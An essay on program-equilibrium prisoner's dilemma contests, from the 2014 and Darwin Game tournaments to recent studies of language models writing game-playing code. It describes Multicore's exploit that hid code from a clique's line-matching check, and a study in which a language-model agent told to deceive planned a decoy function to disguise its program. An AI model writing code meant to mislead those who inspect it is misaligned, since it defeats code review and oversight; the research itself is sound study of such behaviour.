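TatForTit won by defecting near the end of its matches. It defected against CheeseBot on turn 98 and against DavidMonRoBot on turn 99, and both matches then ended in mutual defection. It beat CheeseBot by 298 to 293 and DavidMonRoBot by 300 to 295, for a total of 598 points. DavidMonRoBot had 595, and CheeseBot was eliminated with 593. TatForTit then beat DavidMonRoBot again, by 300 to 295.

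By defecting against CheeseBot, TatForTit scored 2 points fewer than it would have with full cooperation, while CheeseBot scored 7 fewer. CheeseBot's author remarked that this would be a stupid move for a player who wanted points but a good one in a tournament. The defection may also have been an accident. One entrant reported that a typo made their bot assume it would repeat its own last move, and tetronian2's description of TatForTit contains the same assumption.

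TatForTit survived the first round in only 36 tournaments and won 32 of them. In the other four, VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot also survived the first round, and both bots dropped out in the second. They defected against each other for almost a whole match, which ended 104 to 99.

V_V, who wrote VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot, disclosed after the results that tetronian2 had entered two of V_V's bots, although the rules allowed one per person. V_V had first submitted SimpleTFTseerBot and then asked tetronian2 to replace it with VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot. V_V doubted that the mistake had mattered, because the older bot did poorly and was not designed to help the newer one. But it may have helped by accident, because six of the eleven bots normally survived the first round, and only five of ten would have. VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot was competing with TwoFacedTit and TatForTit for the last two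 places, so it might have been eliminated if there had been one fewer.

### Why cooperation did better in 2014

Repetition is the most obvious explanation. In Mennen's contest, a program could reward cooperation only if it could predict its opponent's move, whereas in 2014 it could simply respond to the opponent's previous move. A DefectBot gets 104 points from a match against Tit-for-Tat, about a third of what it could have scored by cooperating. James Miller submitted the 2014 contest's only DefectBot, which was eliminated in the first round.

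The other changes could have helped too:

- Nearly all the bots were deterministic, so an erratic program had little chance of a lucky win. All 1,000 tournaments followed one of just five sequences of eliminations.
- Elimination removed the weak bots that a defector could have lived on.
- Programs had a ready-made way to simulate an opponent with a time limit, and did not have to write their own or search through code.
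- Entrants knew how the 2013 contest had gone. Nobody submitted a CooperateBot or a coin-flipper.

Cooperation did not depend on the eliminations, because CheeseBot had the highest average score in the first round, before any eliminations took place. SimHatingTitForTat had the second-highest average without running any simulations. It played Tit-for-Tat but defected against any opponent that had ever departed from Tit-for-Tat. Low variance cannot be the whole explanation either, because averaging Mennen's contest over 100 reruns did not help the cooperators.

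The comparison can't show how much each change contributed, because tetronian2 made all the changes at once and also changed the payoffs, and the two contests had different entrants. Separating the effects would require running the same programs while changing one rule at a time. Mennen's entries could not have played in 2014 without being rewritten, because they took source code as input.

Running an opponent also reveals less than reading its source code. A participant asked how, without running a million simulations, a bot could distinguish a CooperateBot from a program that defects once in ten million turns. tetronian2 answered that this was part of the challenge. A commenter argued that, for the same reason, the contest was not really about program equilibrium and a CliqueBot was impossible.

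### The Darwin Game

Cliques returned in 2020, when the LessWrong user lsusr ran a contest in which programs could again read each other's code. The rules in lsusr's *The Darwin Game* (2020) follow a game Zvi had described earlier. On each turn, both players choose a whole number from 0 to 5. If the numbers add up to 5 or less, each player scores its own number, and otherwise neither scores. One commenter pointed out that this is a bargaining game rather than a prisoner's dilemma. The fair outcome is to alternate between 2 and 3, but a program that always plays 3 does better against one that responds with 2.

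Each entry started with 100 copies in a common pool. lsusr paired the copies at random for matches of at least 100 turns, and an entry's share of all the points became its share of the pool in the next round. A copy that met another copy of the same program automatically got 2.5 points per turn, the most that both could get at once, so entrants did not have to write code to recognise their own programs. lsusr made this rule partly because they had promised to write bots for non-programmers and did not want to implement a series of home-made recognition schemes. The rule was also meant to reward early aggression, since a program with many copies would meet itself more often.

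Vanilla_cabs organised a clique and wrote its program, CloneBot, which cooperated fully with any opponent whose code matched its own, ignoring one section that each member could write freely. That section would not run until round 90, when the clique expected to have eliminated everyone else and its members would compete with each other. The design resembled the Scheme template from Mennen's announcement thread, except that members would use their own code against each other instead of against outsiders.

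Measure, another entrant, refused to join and asked how surprised the members would be if someone got past the check. According to *The Darwin Game*, Measure considered the clones "a straightforward example of a bad equilibrium". Multicore joined in order to betray them, and got past the check as follows:

1. CloneBot split the opponent's text into lines with a standard Python command and compared them with its own.
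2. That command treats an obscure character, the ASCII group separator, as the end of a line. Python itself does not when it runs a program.
3. Multicore replaced the line breaks after a comment in the shared code with this character. The check still found all the right lines, but Python treated the rest of the shared code as part of the comment and skipped it.
4. Multicore's own code therefore ran from the first round.

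Multicore took more than eight hours to find this exploit. It would not have worked on the Scheme template, which ignored comments when comparing programs. Vanilla_cabs had deliberately left an easier flaw in an early version to see who would report it. About three people saw the flaw, but only one reported it, and Vanilla_cabs did not trust that person either.

Multicore's program, EarlyBirdMimicBot, kept cooperating with the clones but could treat outsiders as it liked, while the real clones followed the shared code. It overtook Measure's program between rounds 21 and 40 and eventually drove out all the others. The clones died out before round 90, so their private sections never ran. Insub's CooperateBot, which used a few simple rules to settle quickly into a fair split, came second. Zvi, who submitted a description rather than code, came third.

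Vanilla_cabs thought the clique had probably been instrumental in Multicore's victory. Simulation had little to do with it, because Multicore's code for simulating very simple opponents ran only on two "PasswordBots" that other people had submitted to help. In the discussion of the final result in *The Darwin Game*, Zvi pointed out that once all the survivors cooperate, the largest population wins because it meets itself most often, so the early lead was decisive. The outcome was not inevitable, though, since the clique had won one of two earlier runs that lsusr made with faults in the game's code.

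### Programs of at most 240 characters

Isaac King's contest on Manifold was closer to Mennen's. In Manifold's *Which <=240 character program wins the iterated prisoner's dilemma?*, each JavaScript program received its opponent's source code, its own source code, the match history and a function for running other programs. The payoffs were 3, 2, 1 and 0, as in Mennen's tournament. Each match lasted a random number of games from 1 to 100, and a program's score for the match was its average payoff per game. Every program also played itself.

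People submitted 62 programs, and 42 remained in the final tournament. King removed eight beforehand, mostly for altering variables that other programs shared, and twelve during the runs, eight of them for syntax errors. He disqualified one because it simulated a program that shut down the whole tournament whenever it detected a simulation.

| Program | Place | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Multicore's private entry | 1 | 85.5 |
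| Benjamin Cosman's private entry | 2 | 80.0 |
| Daniel Filan's private entry | 3 | 76.7 |
| Tit-for-Tat | 10 | 66.2 |
| DefectBot | 26 | 57.0 |
| CooperateBot | 42 | 42.3 |

If every program had always cooperated, each would have scored 84. Only Multicore's program scored higher. It simulated the opponent to see what the opponent would do on the current turn, and on the next two turns if Multicore's program defected twice. If the opponent cooperated at first and then punished the defections by defecting on both later turns, Multicore's program played Tit-for-Tat. Otherwise it defected. To avoid an infinite regress, it showed the simulated opponent a Tit-for-Tat program instead of itself. It also contained its own version of King's function for running programs, because the original left traces that an opponent could detect.

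Multicore had help from four "shill" programs, which cooperated only with particular opponents. A user called roma submitted three of them, without any arrangement with Multicore. Manifold let people bet on the winner, and roma thought the best way to make money was to pick a good program, submit others that would help it, and bet on it. Multicore calculated that the top five would have finished in the same order without the shills, but the winner would probably have scored less than 84. If each shill gave it 3 points per game, ordinary mutual cooperation in those games would have lowered its total to about 81.5.

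These results help answer the question that the 2014 contest left open. King kept Mennen's payoffs and visible source code and had no elimination rounds, but used repeated matches. DefectBot scored below the field's average of 59.5, whereas in the reruns of Mennen's contest selbram's K, which always defected, averaged well above the rest. This is further evidence that repetition was the main cause. Repetition did not make the field more cooperative overall. The scoring formula implies that King's programs cooperated about 42% of the time, compared with 47% in Mennen's tournament.

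Other differences between the contests also favoured cooperation in King's. Each program played a copy of itself, so every program that cooperated with itself gained an extra point. Entrants had to publish all but one of their programs, so others could prepare for most of the field. Cosman's program, which placed second, did so by storing responses to particular opponents.

### Programs written by language models

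Several entrants in 2013 had ideas they could not implement in Scheme. Language models remove much of that difficulty, and researchers have begun to use them as players. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) begins by testing whether models can understand an opponent's code. The researchers gave twelve models the source of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten turns with an opponent that always cooperates.

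The best model, o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time. When the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings, it was still right 84.2% of the time. An entry like U, which searched for words such as "quine", would not have found them in the renamed code. The models did worse on programs that used random numbers. Some of those errors were unavoidable, because the correct answer came from running the program, and such a program can behave differently each time.

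Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents running the model Kimi K2 write Python programs. In each of ten rounds, two agents each wrote a program, and the two programs played a ten-turn match in which each could read the other's current source. Before writing its next program, each agent saw its opponent's previous code and the results so far. The researchers told some agents to maximise their score, some to do so cooperatively, and some to deceive the opponent where that would help.

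The cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against what the opponent had done before. The deceptive ones tried more often to exploit weaknesses, but did not do much better than their opponents. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid, one deceptive agent planned to write a program that predicted its opponent's next step but looked like a simple rule of thumb. It planned to include a decoy function that would never run, much like the misleading conditional that solipsist posted in 2013, but left the decoy out of the finished program.

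Programs read their opponent's code much more in the first round than in later ones. In the prisoner's dilemma they also became simpler and moved towards variants of Tit-for-Tat. Once an agent had seen how its opponent played, it had less need to analyse the code during the match. When the researchers modelled a population in which successful types spread, both all-cooperative and all-deceptive populations could be stable in the prisoner's dilemma. In the coin game, agents that simply maximised their score came to dominate the population.

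The same work includes a modern version of the clique problem. The researchers asked another model, DeepSeek-V3, to write programs that cooperated with similar programs, without telling it what the opponent's program would look like. In ten matches of 20 turns, the programs cooperated on 85.5% of their moves, including 305 of the 306 that followed mutual cooperation. Independent entrants in Mennen's contest had no comparable success, but two instances of the same model wrote these programs from the same instructions. The instructions also suggested cooperating at first and using Tit-for-Tat when in doubt, so recognising similar code may explain little of the result.

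In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, a language model reads the opponent's code, writes a program to play well against it, and revises that program using its scores and the results of automatic tests for errors. The players then take turns responding to each other. The method solved several coordination games and a task in which agents gather food on a grid. An entrant in Mennen's contest had to submit one program before seeing any opponent, so they could not have revised it this way.

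*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) replaces code with strategies written in ordinary English. A language model reads both players' strategies and decides whether one player shares a sum of money equally with the other or takes it all. The players then swap roles, and the two decisions together form a prisoner's dilemma. Glass argues that analysis failed in the 2013 contest, citing the fact that the top three programs ignored their opponents. This was true in the official run, but the two programs with the best averages in the reruns both examined their opponents' code. The paper also wrongly credits the contest to Fallenstein.

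Glass's field consisted of nine strategies. Mirror, which shared with anyone who would share with it, came first. Generous always shared and Selfish always took, and they came last. In Glass's scoring, one act of sharing received makes up for about five given, while in Mennen's, one cooperation received makes up for only two. Rescoring the same decisions with Mennen's payoffs shows how much this matters:

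| Strategy | Times it shared | Times others shared with it | Glass's score | Score with Mennen's payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | 8 | 8 | 59.1 | 17 |
| Cooperation coalition | 3 | 7 | 59.0 | 20 |
| Chivalry | 5 | 7 | 57.7 | 18 |
| Generous | 9 | 5 | 48.1 | 10 |
| Selfish | 0 | 1 | 40.4 | 11 |

The counts include each strategy's game against itself. Without those games, Cooperation coalition, which shared only with cooperative strategies that did not also give to defectors, would move into first place. Selfish would pass Generous, but these two unconditional strategies would stay at the bottom. The main difference from Mennen's tournament is that seven of Glass's nine strategies depended on the opponent, and only Generous shared with Selfish.

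The language model also settled a problem that Mennen's entrants had to solve themselves. Two copies of Mirror, like two simple MimicBots, each depend on the other's decision, so both sharing and both taking would be consistent. The model chose sharing, which Glass attributes to the model's role as referee and not to the strategy. Two other models agreed with the first on 79 and 78 of the same 81 cases.
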